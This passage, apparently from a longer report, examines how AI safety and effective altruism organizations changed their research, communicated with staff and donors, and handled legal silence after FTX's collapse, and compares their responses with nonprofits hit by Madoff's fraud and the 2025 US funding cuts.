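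It published three of the 13 in early 2023, on subjects including prizes for AI alignment research and ways to increase food production quickly in a nuclear winter. The researchers had not revised the conclusions since the collapse, and they warned readers that the studies' cost-effectiveness standard was "probably outdated". Zhang thought the scoring model was nearly good enough for outsiders to use, but less useful to them than it would have been before the collapse. The team later published a rough list of project titles from this work and kept most of the rest private.

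Some of this research could become useful again if large donors return. In *Philanthropy Needs Ambitious Projects Immediately* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog expects the OpenAI foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees to make about $50 billion a year available for charity. But a future funder would have to update the cost estimates and find people to run the projects, so the prospect of new money isn't a strong reason to think the team should have finished all 20 studies in 2022.

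The collapse also affected Zhang's work on shelters, which might help some people survive a catastrophe such as an extreme pandemic. During 2022 he had written plans, looked for a leader and recommended grants to two people exploring this kind of work. By the end of the year he thought building full shelters was below the funding bar but preliminary research was still worthwhile.

He said he changed his mind because there was much less money and he expected advanced AI to arrive relatively soon. He had also failed to find anyone who was an excellent fit to lead the full project, so the shelters might not have gone ahead even if FTX had survived.

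### Choosing a new direction

Zhang saw two leading options for 2023. The team could keep developing ideas for new organizations and projects, or it could join Rethink Priorities' AI governance and strategy team and study how to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. He thought more research on megaprojects was possible but unlikely. He also wondered whether the collapse had created new problems that needed study, such as weaknesses in how the effective altruism movement was organized.

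He planned to consult advisers and involve the whole team, but expected to make the final decision himself. The review took about three months, and the researchers continued some of their existing projects during that time. A group with four months of funding left would have had to choose much faster.

In its strategy for 2023, Rethink Priorities reported that everyone on the team had consistently preferred to support new projects. They thought few others in effective altruism were doing this, and Rethink Priorities had experienced operations staff who could help founders. This work would also add variety to the longtermism department, which already had an AI governance team.

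The team dropped its focus on megaprojects and renamed itself the Existential Security team. It planned to spend 65% of its time on new projects, 25% on broad strategic questions, such as what kind of effective altruism movement would be best, and 10% on opportunities that came up during the year. It aimed to write five detailed proposals by the end of June and launch one project by the end of October.

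Snodin led this work. Zhang stopped managing and pursued his own research. He said he had never really wanted to be a manager and that health and personal problems had left him less time for it, so his change of job is poor evidence of the effects of FTX's collapse.

### From 300 ideas to one new project

In June 2023, the four people working on the plan changed it again. They dropped the strategic questions and the flexible time, and decided to support only AI projects. Most of their best ideas were already about AI, and growing public concern had made such projects seem more achievable. That month they published 20 ideas in Rethink Priorities' *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk*.

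Rethink Priorities also changed how it judged ideas. *Existential Security Incubation*, its page about the new program, lists "pilotability" as a criterion, meaning whether an idea could be tried on a small scale first. It also replaces "impact at scale" with "potential impact". Both changes suited founders who would have to prove themselves before they could raise much money.

By December, the researchers had collected about 300 ideas, seriously considered 19 and looked for founders for four. One new project was almost ready to start. It would help university students who were worried about extreme risks from AI prepare for careers in US policy. The team had also begun its own AI advocacy project. In an application for money to hire a temporary researcher, Rethink Priorities (2023) had moved the target for the first launch from October to November, but the founders were now due to start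 in January 2024.

Snodin estimated that this work had taken two and a half years of full-time labor, excluding the advocacy project. That is about $400,000 at the team's 2022 costs, and the new project would get roughly another $65,000 to start. The value of this spending depends on what the project achieved. The same staff might have launched more than one project if they had had better access to money and founders.

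The team then moved away from incubation. Snodin's main reasons were scarce funding, a weaker supply of founders than he had expected, and the difficulty of starting AI projects with a team of generalists. The team had made its projects smaller, but they still needed outside funding. He now thought creating new organizations was less valuable when existing ones were also short of money. The team would no longer look for outside founders by default and would consider running important projects itself.

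Joining the AI governance team, an option the researchers had rejected, might have addressed their lack of specialist knowledge. But that team already existed, so adding them to it would have done less to fill a gap. In early 2023 they also could not have known that they would be working only on AI by June.

### How much did FTX change?

Rethink Priorities attributed the end of the megaproject focus to changes in funding after FTX's collapse. But Zhang wrote that the team had already shifted toward smaller projects in practice, independently of the funding changes. Good small projects had been much easier to find than good large ones, and some team members preferred working on small ones. Others had also criticized the "megaproject" label for unrelated reasons.

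Zhang was writing partly for potential funders, so he had some reason to present the team as adaptable. But the team's work in 2022 supports his account. Its members had helped start Condor Camp, which ran a workshop for 13 Brazilian students, and Pathfinder, a career advice service that had helped or was helping 110 people. Both began before November and cost far less than hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the 2023 strategy, most of the ideas the team liked best had never been "mega", although some could have grown a lot.

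FTX's collapse interrupted the speedruns, made their conclusions less reliable and prompted a formal review of the team's purpose. It also made shelters harder to justify, and it seems to have led the team to drop a goal it was already neglecting. But the team would probably have done more work on small projects in 2023 anyway, and its decision in June to work only on AI had other causes.

### Other research agendas

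Few other AI safety groups seem to have publicly blamed lost funding for a change in their research. The Legal Priorities Project, which studied how law could reduce existential risk, changed its agenda after the collapse, but mainly for other reasons. In 2023 it planned to work more on AI and US law, and not to start any major new projects on general legal protection for future generations.

The group gave five reasons for its new priorities. Advanced AI seemed closer, policymakers were paying more attention to it, and researchers had a better idea of which safety measures might work. The group also expected further work on future generations to achieve less, because it had already made much of the case. Finally, it said legal academics and policymakers had become less receptive to explicitly longtermist work since FTX collapsed.

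FTX affected the Legal Priorities Project's research through its reputation rather than its income. The group raised about $1.3 million in 2022 and spent $1.1 million. Its shift toward AI had begun before the end of the year, so FTX's collapse probably strengthened a decision already under way.

Unlike the General Longtermism team, CLR was short of money, but its main research was still useful. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* described plans to continue testing how language models behave in situations that call for cooperation and developing ways to prevent conflict between AI systems. This work was meant to influence how developers build AI, so its value didn't depend on a donor having hundreds of millions of dollars to spend.

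## Telling staff, grantees and the public

Managers had to explain these decisions, often before they had finished making them. Employees wanted to know whether they would be paid, and for how long. Job candidates about to resign from other jobs and students about to book flights needed to know whether the offer or program still stood. Funders needed to know the size of the funding gap and have some idea of the organization's legal exposure. In the discussion under *CEA serious incident report*, one commenter said they generally would not donate to a group that FTX liabilities could ruin, because a gift made in December 2022 might end up with FTX's creditors. The public mostly wanted to know how close the organization had been to Bankman-Fried.

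### The first statements

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups, published its *Statement on recent events* (2022), about 100 words long, on 12 November, the day after the bankruptcy. CEA expressed sympathy for FTX's customers and wrote that if FTX's executives had lied to customers or defrauded them, they had not followed the principles of effective altruism. The "if" was sensible because outsiders had so few facts. But CEA did not mention its own money, staff, events or ties to Bankman-Fried, so the statement was little use to anyone who worked for CEA or depended on it.

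80,000 Hours, the career advice group, had more to explain because it had promoted Bankman-Fried as a model. Its *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) acknowledged this and said the group would remove passages presenting him as a positive example, but leave up other discussions of him that seemed important for transparency, such as a 2021 post on the growth of effective altruism. That was a good way to stop recommending him without appearing to erase the record.

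The group later added dated notes to the page. On 30 November, nearly three weeks after the Future Fund's whole team resigned, the group said it had removed links that recommended the fund as a place to work or apply for money. It did not discuss any FTX money it had received or expected.

Open Philanthropy's grantees got more practical information. Holden Karnofsky's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* used a question-and-answer format, which let grantees find the relevant answer quickly. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would honor its existing commitments and pay to prevent costly disruptions to its core grantees' work. It was pausing most new longtermist funding but would still consider urgent requests, and it expected no immediate change to its global health grants. On the question of fraud, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't understand the situation very well.

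Reporters also sought comment. Within three days of the bankruptcy, the founder of Our World in Data confirmed to Fortune (2022) that the organization had turned down the fund's money. HelixNano, a biotechnology company on the fund's grant list, and Nick Beckstead, who had led the fund, did not respond. Readers couldn't tell whether those who didn't respond were hiding something, following legal advice or simply busy.

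### Rethink Priorities' statement

Rethink Priorities waited until 23 November and reported much more. Wildeford and colleagues announced that they planned no layoffs or pay cuts and named the three teams whose hiring they had mostly paused. They knew of no significant legal exposure other than possible clawbacks of past FTX donations, which their lawyers were looking into. They didn't say how much FTX had given them. They offered to share with other organizations what they had learned about clawbacks, and gave a colleague's name and email address for contact.

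They also promised to publish more about their plans within days, and two days later they published the funding gaps described earlier. When a reader asked which jobs the pause affected, Peter Wildeford answered in the comments but declined to guess what other organizations were doing.

Most of the discussion, however, was about the sentence in which Rethink Priorities' leaders condemned any potential fraud or misuse of customer funds at FTX "unequivocally and in the strongest possible terms". Oliver Habryka objected that nobody yet knew everything that had happened at FTX, that fraud is a broad category, and that some of FTX's many employees seemed well-intentioned. If a junior employee turned out to have committed a minor fraud for a defensible reason, he argued, Rethink Priorities would have to either condemn someone it thought had acted reasonably or defend them and leave readers of its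 earlier statement feeling betrayed.

Habryka thought it very likely that people at FTX had committed reckless and highly immoral fraud, and he was willing to condemn that, but he objected to the statement's imprecision. He had often discussed with effective altruists when lying might be justified, and he felt "gaslit" when prominent members of the movement suddenly adopted absolute language. He also thought that people who write joint statements often end up making claims none of them believes. Still, he preferred this statement to having none.

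One commenter defended the post's wording as a "Public Media Statement", in which each sentence has to represent the organization's view fairly by itself because a journalist may quote it alone. A milder condemnation might also have misrepresented how strongly the leaders felt. A colleague at Rethink Priorities, who had read an earlier draft, saw the post mainly as an update for staff, funders and collaborators. The condemnation takes up only one of its seven paragraphs.

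These replies explain why Rethink Priorities couldn't attach a list of exceptions to its condemnation, but not why it needed such strong wording. A sentence condemning the misuse of customers' deposits would have been just as safe to quote, and CEA's conditional wording would also have worked. The colleague later said it was a mistake not to question "strongest possible terms" in the draft.

But Habryka overstated his case. His example of lying to the Gestapo to protect Jews has little to do with a crypto exchange, and the leaders had explicitly limited their condemnation to FTX. Most readers probably took the sentence to mean that stealing $8 billion from customers is bad, as another commenter expected. The same commenter also thought the sentence would make readers more likely to ignore Rethink Priorities when it condemned something important. This is a serious problem for a research organization,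 because its influence depends on readers trusting its judgments.

Habryka also predicted that people would pay more attention to the condemnation than to the operational news. Commenters did, though mainly because of his own objection.

### A short notice, a vague phrase and an office chat

ARC announced in fewer than 170 words that it would return its FTX grant. It gave the amount, its reasons and the circumstances in which it might change its mind, and promised to post an update on the same page, which it did in 2024. Habryka cited the announcement as one that did not go beyond what its writers knew. ARC could be this open because it intended to give up the money. A group that planned to fight for its grant might have harmed its legal case by writing that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers.

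The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) told donors the size of its budget cut, its months of runway and three fundraising goals, but attributed the shortfall only to "recent events". It did not explain this wording, though it may have wanted to protect a donor's privacy or been following legal advice. Donors could work out how long CLR's money would last, but they could not judge whether the problem would recur, since a donor with a frozen account might recover but a bankrupt one may never give again. CLR's appeal also listed Ruairi Donnelly as chair of its board without mentioning his former job at FTX.

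CLR's appeal was clearer for people hoping to join its programs. CLR planned to repeat its introductory fellowship, summer research fellowship and retreat only if it had the resources, so applicants would at least have known to make other plans.

Lightcone first announced the closure of its offices to the people who used them, in a workplace chat on 26 January 2023. Ben Pace had already spent about 12 hours interviewing users. His message gave the closing date and reasons, and he asked anyone the closure would put in a difficult position to contact the team. He also provided an anonymous feedback form and separate channels for discussing the decision and future plans. The team planned to answer questions over lunch at the office the next day.

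Lightcone Infrastructure publicly posted a copy of the announcement two or three weeks after users received it. According to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, when one user asked why Lightcone's work for the community might be harmful, Habryka answered at length and called FTX the obvious example of how such work could go wrong. A reader complained that the link to the feedback form was missing, and another explained that the form was only for people who had used the offices.

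Lightcone chose which messages to publish and left out most of the users' replies. The published messages are good evidence of how the team explained its decision, but not of how users reacted.

| Organization | Date | Jobs and pay | Funding gap | Ties to FTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEA | 12 November 2022 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 80,000 Hours | By 24 November 2022 | Nothing | Nothing | Its promotion of Bankman-Fried |
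| Rethink Priorities | 23 November 2022 | No layoffs or pay cuts planned | Figures two days later | Past donations, without an amount |
| ARC | Late 2022 | Nothing | Other supporters would fill it | A $1.25 million grant |
| CLR | December 2022 | Voluntary pay cuts | Three fundraising goals | "Recent events" |
| Lightcone | 26 January 2023 | Nothing | Nothing | One source of its doubts |

None of the six disclosed how much FTX money it had expected, so donors could see the gap in some budgets but not how much of it FTX had caused.

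### Why lawyers advised silence

Effective Ventures, the legal home of CEA and 80,000 Hours, restricted what its staff and board members could say. The fullest account is *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024). Zach Robinson joined as head of the American charity in January 2023, after the policy began, and mostly left communications to others. He reconstructed the reasons for the policy from several people's accounts.

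In November and December 2022, staff needed central approval for any public communication about FTX. The charities loosened the policy slightly in late December. From February 2023, staff needed approval only to discuss Effective Ventures' legal structure or its relationship with FTX.

The lawyers' main concern was that the FTX estate could use public statements against the charities. In a lawsuit, the other side can demand documents, question witnesses under oath and look for contradictions. An employee who writes in a blog post that she always had doubts about Bankman-Fried may mean that she wishes she had been braver, but an opposing lawyer could cite the post to argue that her charity hadn't accepted his money in good faith.

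Publishing even simple facts was risky, because a wrong figure released in November could have looked like a lie a year later. Effective Ventures took a long time to work out how much FTX money it had. Staff had to establish which of the two charities held the money, whether to include payments from Alameda and how much they had already spent. They also had to account for promised grants that had not arrived, and some projects had spent promised FTX money before receiving it.

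Effective Ventures was also a fiscal sponsor, with 11 projects and three independent researchers by November 2022. If CEA discussed FTX, all the others would share the legal risk, including those that gained nothing from it.

Legal privilege made it harder to explain any of this to staff. Privilege lets a client keep its lawyers' advice out of court, but the client can lose that protection by passing the advice on. Effective Ventures had to consider both British law, which protected less information, and American law, which brought a greater risk of lawsuits. Managers therefore couldn't simply forward the lawyers' reasoning to the staff they were asking to stay quiet.

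In *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024), Will MacAskill, who had been on the Future Fund's team and the board of the British charity, wrote that he drafted a post soon after the collapse but his own lawyers opposed publishing it. Advisers expected the situation to be clearer by January 2023, then kept pushing the date back. By March he had a new draft and was ready to publish.

This time Mintz, the law firm investigating Effective Ventures' relationship with FTX, objected. The firm feared that his account would influence other witnesses, and he recalled that it might have considered resigning if he had published. Effective Ventures generally deferred to Mintz but couldn't share its own legal advice with him, so he struggled to judge whether he should stay silent. He finally recorded interviews about FTX in March 2024, 16 months after the bankruptcy.

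Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees. The charities published the conclusion but not the details, to preserve legal privilege and protect people who had spoken in confidence.

In *Media attention on EA again*, a CEA staff member also warned groups and individuals outside the two charities that any public comment about FTX could have legal implications. The staff member thought it was an especially hard time to give interviews and suggested asking CEA's head of communications for advice.

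### What silence cost

Robinson concluded that the policy "seriously worsened community sense-making", hurt many people connected to Effective Ventures and reduced trust in the movement's leaders. The people who knew most about FTX were often the least able to discuss it. Some employees were so scared or confused that they stayed quiet even after the rules changed.

Silence also made ordinary reports harder to believe. CEA's annual review described 2022 as "a year of continued growth", and a reader objected in *2022 was a year of continued growth for CEA and our programs*. The reader argued that after such a huge event, a review should focus less on the usual measures of growth and more on strategy. The reader accepted that legal constraints might delay that discussion but still wanted it.

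One commenter on MacAskill's post suggested that it might have been worth risking a fifth of community building's dollar value on lawsuits to spare people so much frustration. Another commenter had little doubt that silence had been in MacAskill's personal interest. But a charity's lawyers focus on its legal risks, and might give too little weight to the harm silence did to the wider movement. The same commenter pointed out that someone who speaks freely may impose legal costs on people who never agreed to the risk.

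Robinson remained very unsure whether the policy had been a mistake. It may have prevented undeserved lawsuits, but nobody can tell whether it did. The case for silence was strongest in the first weeks, when the charities didn't know their own exposure and had little time to check each statement, and it weakened as they learned more. When managers pressed their lawyers to explain the restrictions, they often found that the advice was too broad and staff could safely discuss more subjects.

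Effective Ventures also kept underestimating how long the legal proceedings would take. A two-month silence is much easier to justify than a 16-month one, and managers who repeatedly expected a short silence may never have properly considered whether a long one was justified. Robinson thought the charities should have learned much sooner how legal privilege worked, instead of spending so much time on individual requests to speak. He also thought they should have explained the policy more clearly in public. Two board members had planned to do so but resigned, and he later put off finishing their drafts.

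### People further down the chain

The Future Fund's team left quickly, but Beckstead and colleagues apologized to grantees for the "difficult, painful, and stressful position" they were in and gave them an email address. Many AI grantees also had a closer contact, because most of the fund's AI grants had come through regrantors.

One regrantor, Linch Zhang, wrote in his year-end review for Rethink Priorities that he had tried to reach all ten people and groups he had recommended for grants, and had offered emotional and practical help when he could. He asked anyone he had missed, or who hadn't heard enough from him, to get in touch. He felt "rather sorry" that his recommendations had unintentionally disrupted people's work and lives and left them with money whose legal and moral status was uncertain.

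Zhang had only ten recipients, so he could contact each one personally. He could listen and help them plan, but he could not restore their grants. He didn't report how many he reached, and the recipients have apparently not published their side. It is also unknown how many other regrantors contacted their recipients. The fund had asked regrantors not to identify themselves publicly, originally because of concerns about status and conflicts of interest, so outsiders have no complete list of them.

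*Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* directed anyone who received a subpoena to CEA's community health team, which could offer support but not legal advice. It said most readers were extremely unlikely to receive one soon.

### What employees heard

Very little of what managers told their own staff is public. Lightcone's messages were for office users, most of whom worked for someone else. At Rethink Priorities, at least one colleague read a draft of the public statement before it was released, but it is unclear when the rest learned that their jobs were safe. CLR must have discussed money with its employees before announcing voluntary pay cuts, but it didn't describe how it had asked them. An employee may find it hard to refuse a voluntary cut when the organization has only a few months of money. CLR did not measure morale, though its impression was that personal factors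 affected morale more than events at the organization did.

Two people at projects sponsored by Effective Ventures commented on Robinson's post, in the discussion headed *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to "intelligence" and "value alignment"*. An employee of 80,000 Hours already knew the broad story but found many of the details new, nearly two years after the collapse. The head of Giving What We Can wrote that the communications policy had "real costs for the community" but believed the team had acted with integrity. Both were commenting publicly on a powerful colleague's post, and people with harsher opinions may have kept them private.

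### What a useful message contained

The most useful messages told people early whether their funding or jobs would continue. Karnofsky told grantees that Open Philanthropy would keep its existing commitments, and Wildeford and colleagues told employees that they planned no layoffs or pay cuts. An organization that can't offer that reassurance can say when its support will end, as Lightcone did when it gave office users eight weeks' notice.

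Donors also needed numbers. ARC gave the size of its FTX grant, while CLR gave its runway and what each fundraising goal would pay for. But CLR explained its shortfall vaguely, and its figures would have been more useful if it had said whether it had lost a grant, a donor or access to an account.

A good message also told readers what might change and when they would hear more. ARC described what could lead it to keep the money, and Rethink Priorities published its funding figures within a few days, as promised. If legal advice prevents an organization from answering, it can say so and give a date when it will review the restriction. Effective Ventures' experience suggests doing this rather than predicting when the organization will be able to answer.

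Finally, people needed someone to ask. Rethink Priorities named a contact for clawback questions, Lightcone set aside a lunch for questions, and Zhang invited messages from grantees he had missed. A small group might need only a short statement: "We have lost a $400,000 grant we expected. Our remaining money covers salaries until June. We will decide about the summer fellowship by 15 January, and Maria can answer questions until then."

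## How other nonprofits responded when a major funder disappeared

The closest precedent for the loss of the Future Fund came 14 years earlier. On 11 December 2008, the investment manager Bernard Madoff reportedly admitted that his business was a giant Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Within days, at least five foundations announced they would close, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Scandal's Wake*. They included the Picower Foundation, which had assets of almost $1 billion, and the JEHT Foundation in New York, which supported criminal justice reform and human rights. Those two had been giving away more than $50 million a year.

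### What Madoff's fraud cost grantees

JEHT had no endowment. Its founders, Jeanne and Kenneth Levy-Church, gave it money every year, and Madoff managed their fortune. Its grantees therefore depended on a single source of wealth, as the Future Fund's did. In a notice quoted by Youth Today, JEHT told grantees that it could not pay outstanding grants or the rest of its multiyear grants, and would not consider proposals already under review. Some people also lost money that JEHT had not formally promised. D Magazine reported that JEHT had been about to give millions to pilot projects to reduce crime in Texas.

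The Equal Justice Initiative (EJI), an Alabama charity that represents prisoners, had relied on JEHT for nearly a quarter of its annual budget. It had expected a payment in late December to cover its 2008 costs (EJI 2009), so it had probably spent much of that money before learning that it would not arrive.

The payment was the first from a three-year, $1.5 million grant. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Feeling the Loss* (2009) reports that the grant would have covered 85% of EJI's budget for challenging sentences of life without parole for crimes committed at 13 or 14. EJI tried to keep its 20 active cases but couldn't afford to pursue those of another 53 prisoners it had identified. Rethink Priorities made a similar choice in its hiring.

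EJI's program survived. In 2012, EJI's director, Bryan Stevenson, argued *Miller v. Alabama*, in which the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory life sentences without parole for people under 18. It is unclear who replaced JEHT's money.

Other grantees cut staff or spending within four months:

| Organization | Funding lost | Cuts by April 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights First | $1.05 million a year | 11 of 68 staff, and a planned budget cut of over 20% |
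| Human Rights Watch | $550,000 | 12 of 270 staff |
| American Civil Liberties Union | $1.5 million over four years | 36 national office jobs, 10% of staff there |
| Center for Reproductive Rights | About $600,000 a year | 5% of a $10 million budget |
| Jewish Outreach Institute | $200,000, or 15% of its budget | 1 of 12 staff, and a salary freeze |

Madoff's fraud explains only part of these cuts. The American Civil Liberties Union lost an average of $375,000 a year, or about $10,400 for each job it eliminated, which is far too little to explain the layoffs. Human Rights First cut its budget by more than $2.1 million, to $8.5 million. That was about twice what it had been getting from the two foundations, and it had already cut $800,000 because of the recession the week before the scandal. In both the Madoff and FTX cases, nonprofits lost funding to a fraud when other donors had less to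 give, because of the recession in the first case and the fall in technology shares in the second.

Other funders replaced some of the money. A fundraising drive matched by Atlantic Philanthropies and George Soros's Open Society Institute raised $1.2 million for four charities. Those two funders and the Ford Foundation also hired a consultant to assess what JEHT's grantees needed. But the Vera Institute of Justice had expected nearly $2 million from JEHT in 2009 and got $200,000 from another foundation. Picower had spent over $4 million a year on seven Parkinson's researchers, and four of them received emergency grants totaling $300,000.

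JEHT's president, Robert Crane, thought the gap it left would be especially hard to fill in criminal justice and voting rights because few foundations worked on them. AI safety also had few funders in 2022. Elisa Massimino, who ran Human Rights First, was more worried about 2010 than 2009 because no foundation had committed to replacing JEHT's money long-term.

### Nonprofits in the recession

These Madoff cases come from news reports, which favor large charities and dramatic losses. Surveys give a better idea of what ordinary nonprofits do when income falls. Salamon, Geller and Spence surveyed more than 1,400 American nonprofits in April 2009 for *Impact of the 2007-09 Economic Recession on Nonprofit Organizations* (2009), and 363 (26%) responded. The groups worked in the arts, education, community development, and services for families and the elderly. The researchers did not claim the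 sample was fully representative, and it contained relatively few small groups.

About half of the respondents had less revenue between September 2008 and March 2009 than in the same months a year earlier. Fundraising was the most common response, with 61% starting or expanding appeals to individual donors. Many also cut spending: 56% cut administrative costs, 41% postponed filling new positions, 39% cut back programs, 34% eliminated staff positions and 33% froze salaries. To pay for operations, 24% used reserves or endowment money.

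Despite these cuts, 73% of the charities surveyed served at least as many people as before, and fewer than 5% thought they were in imminent danger of closing. The second figure probably understates the danger to the sector, because charities that had already closed were unlikely to respond.

Staff cuts continued into the following year. Of 526 groups in a follow-up survey, almost a third ended the period from October 2009 to March 2010 with fewer employees, 23% with more, and 46% with the same number, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Another Study Proves Nonprofits Doing More with Less*. An organization that avoids layoffs in the first few months may still have to make them later.

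### The 2025 cuts to government funding

In late January 2025, the US government began cancelling and freezing grants to nonprofits. The Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, worked with university researchers to survey 2,737 nonprofits between April and June. Two of the researchers described the survey in *A Third of U.S. Nonprofits That Serve Communities Lost Government Funding* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025). The survey was nationally representative but excluded very small nonprofits, hospitals, universities, churches and foundations.

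About a third of the groups had their government funding disrupted: 21% had lost a grant or contract, 27% had faced a delay or freeze, and 6% had received a stop-work order. Some had faced more than one disruption. These figures combine federal, state and local funding.

Among groups with disrupted funding, 29% had already cut staff, compared with 15% of all nonprofits, and 21% were serving fewer people. The Washington Informer reports that 23% of these groups had cut programs, compared with 12% of all nonprofits.

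Comparing groups with disrupted funding to all nonprofits understates the difference, because the total includes the disrupted groups. If exactly a third had disruptions, about 8% of the others cut staff and 6% or 7% cut programs, so the disrupted groups were more than three times as likely to do either.

This is a correlation, and organization size may explain part of it. Nonprofit Brief's *Small Nonprofits Lost More of Their Budget to Cuts* (2026) reports that in the Urban Institute's later results for the whole of 2025, 55% of the largest nonprofits reported a disruption, compared with 20% of the smallest. A group of 200 people is also more likely than a group of three to lose at least one employee in any year. But among small groups that lost government money, those with annual budgets of $50,000 to $99,000 had a median loss of 28% of total revenue.

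Hiring plans also fell, though accounts of the figures differ. The Washington Informer reports that the share of nonprofits planning to hire fell from 52% at the end of 2024 to 38% by mid-2025. The NonProfit Times' *Nonprofits Felt Fed Funding Cuts Before The Shutdown* instead gives figures for two groups, with 53% of all nonprofits planning to hire, compared with 39% of those with disrupted funding.

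In August and September 2025, the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which advises donors, surveyed 408 nonprofits that were more like the AI safety groups (Buteau, Smith Arrillaga and colleagues, 2026, *A Sector in Crisis*). All came from a panel of organizations that had received foundation money, and the median organization had 13 employees and spent $1.7 million a year. Of the 408, 57% had used reserves or were considering it, and 44% had cut staff positions or were considering that. Because these figures include groups that were only considering each step, the share that had taken it is lower.

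*State of Nonprofits 2026* (Grundhoefer, Smith Arrillaga and Buteau, 2026) gives clearer figures for staff cuts, based on answers from 380 of 887 groups in February 2026. About 30% had reduced their staff since January 2025, and more than half of those had lost over a tenth of their employees. One organization lost state funding worth about a third of its budget and laid off half its staff. The share of groups running a deficit rose from 22% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

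### Do reserves and varied funding help?

A reserve can last much longer when a group loses only one funder than when it loses all its income. A reserve that covers R months of full spending can fill a gap equal to a fraction f of the budget for R/f months. EJI lost about a quarter of its income, so a reserve worth three months of spending would have filled the gap for a year if its other donors had kept giving. CLR's six months of runway would have lasted two years if donors had kept covering three-quarters of its costs.

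The evidence that reserves work this well in practice is weak. Salamon and colleagues asked 56 groups that had experienced minimal financial stress how they had avoided it. The most common answer was conservative financial management, at 73%, while 32% credited having already diversified their funding and 18% credited luck.

The answers are the managers' own explanations, and "conservative financial management" could mean large reserves, low debt or cautious budgeting. The researchers also didn't compare these groups' earlier finances with those of struggling groups. If 73% of the struggling groups had been equally conservative, the habit would not have predicted which groups did well.

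Comparing groups that spent their reserves with groups that didn't would also be misleading, because organizations usually draw on reserves when they are in trouble. Spending reserves could therefore look harmful even if it had prevented closures. A better test would measure each group's reserves before the loss and compare groups of similar size that lost similar shares of their income.

Having several sources of income helps only if they don't all fail together. Human Rights First had grants from both the JEHT and Picower foundations, but Madoff held the money behind both. An organization with varied income can also have a program that depends on a single donor, as the Equal Justice Initiative did with its work on young prisoners.

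A funding source that protects nonprofits in one crisis can fail in the next. Salamon and colleagues thought government funding had helped shield nonprofits from the recession, noting that arts groups, which had the least government support, suffered most. In 2025, government funding itself was disrupted, and it made up 42% of the affected groups' revenue.

There is even less evidence about whether cutting early helps. Human Rights First had already reduced its budget when it lost funding from JEHT and Picower, yet it still laid off 16% of its staff. Without the earlier cut, it might have had to lay off more. Grundhoefer and colleagues found that in 2025 and 2026, groups that lost government money were more likely to reduce their services, but this correlation doesn't show whether cutting costs sooner would have preserved them.

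### How the AI safety groups compare

The figures below show how common each response was. The recession figures count actions taken, but some of the later ones include actions that managers were only considering.

| Response | Recession, 2008–09 | Funding cuts, 2025–26 | AI safety groups after FTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay hiring | 41% | 46% considered delaying hiring or other staff costs | Rethink Priorities paused most hiring in three teams |
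| Cut jobs | 34% | 29% of groups with disrupted funding | Redwood laid people off, but the link to FTX is unclear |
| Limit pay | 33% froze salaries | 22% paused pay or benefits, or considered it | CLR made voluntary pay cuts |
| Cut programs | 39% | 23% of groups with disrupted funding | The Center for AI Safety cancelled a contest |
| Use reserves | 24% | 57% did or considered it | Few groups disclosed this |

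Rethink Priorities' hiring pause was an ordinary response. CLR's pay cuts went further than the salary freezes that a third of nonprofits adopted in the recession. ARC's promise to return its whole grant has no equivalent in these surveys, which covered how groups coped with lost income.

The lack of layoffs clearly caused by FTX looks unusual, but there are too few cases to be sure. If Rethink Priorities, CLR and AI Impacts had each independently had a 29% chance of cutting staff, the rate among groups with disrupted government funding, there would still be a 36% chance that none of them did. Rethink Priorities' growth in 2023 wasn't extraordinary either, since 23% of the groups in the 2010 survey had added staff in just six months.

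Small research teams also have less room for partial cuts. Human Rights Watch could lay off 12 people and lose only 4% of its staff, while AI Impacts would have lost 14% by laying off one of its seven employees. Because a single layoff might end a line of research, a small team has more reason to prefer a hiring pause or shorter contract.

But a research team can often postpone a study without immediately harming anyone outside the organization. Many service charities can't delay their work so easily, and 73% of the groups in Grundhoefer and colleagues' survey reported rising demand. A charity with rising demand could still have to turn people away even if it kept the same number of staff.

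The AI safety groups also had one dominant remaining funder, Open Philanthropy, which could organize help quickly. By contrast, four months after JEHT announced its closure, Stevenson had approached several funders for EJI but received support from none of them. A larger number of wealthy donors doesn't guarantee a rescue. Smith Arrillaga (2026) argued in *We're researchers tracking the nonprofit crisis. Philanthropy's response is not enough* that American foundations were failing to meet nonprofits' needs despite holding $1.8 trillion.

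A group that Open Philanthropy rejected had few other places to apply. As in AI safety, competition for the remaining donors after the 2025 federal cuts also affected groups that had lost no funding themselves. In 2026, one American nonprofit leader who had never received federal money found that organizations losing it were approaching the same donors.

FTX grantees were in an even harder position because they also faced possible demands to repay past grants. The 2009 reports on JEHT's grantees describe missing income but mention no demands for repayment, so those charities could apparently use all their reserves to replace what they had lost.
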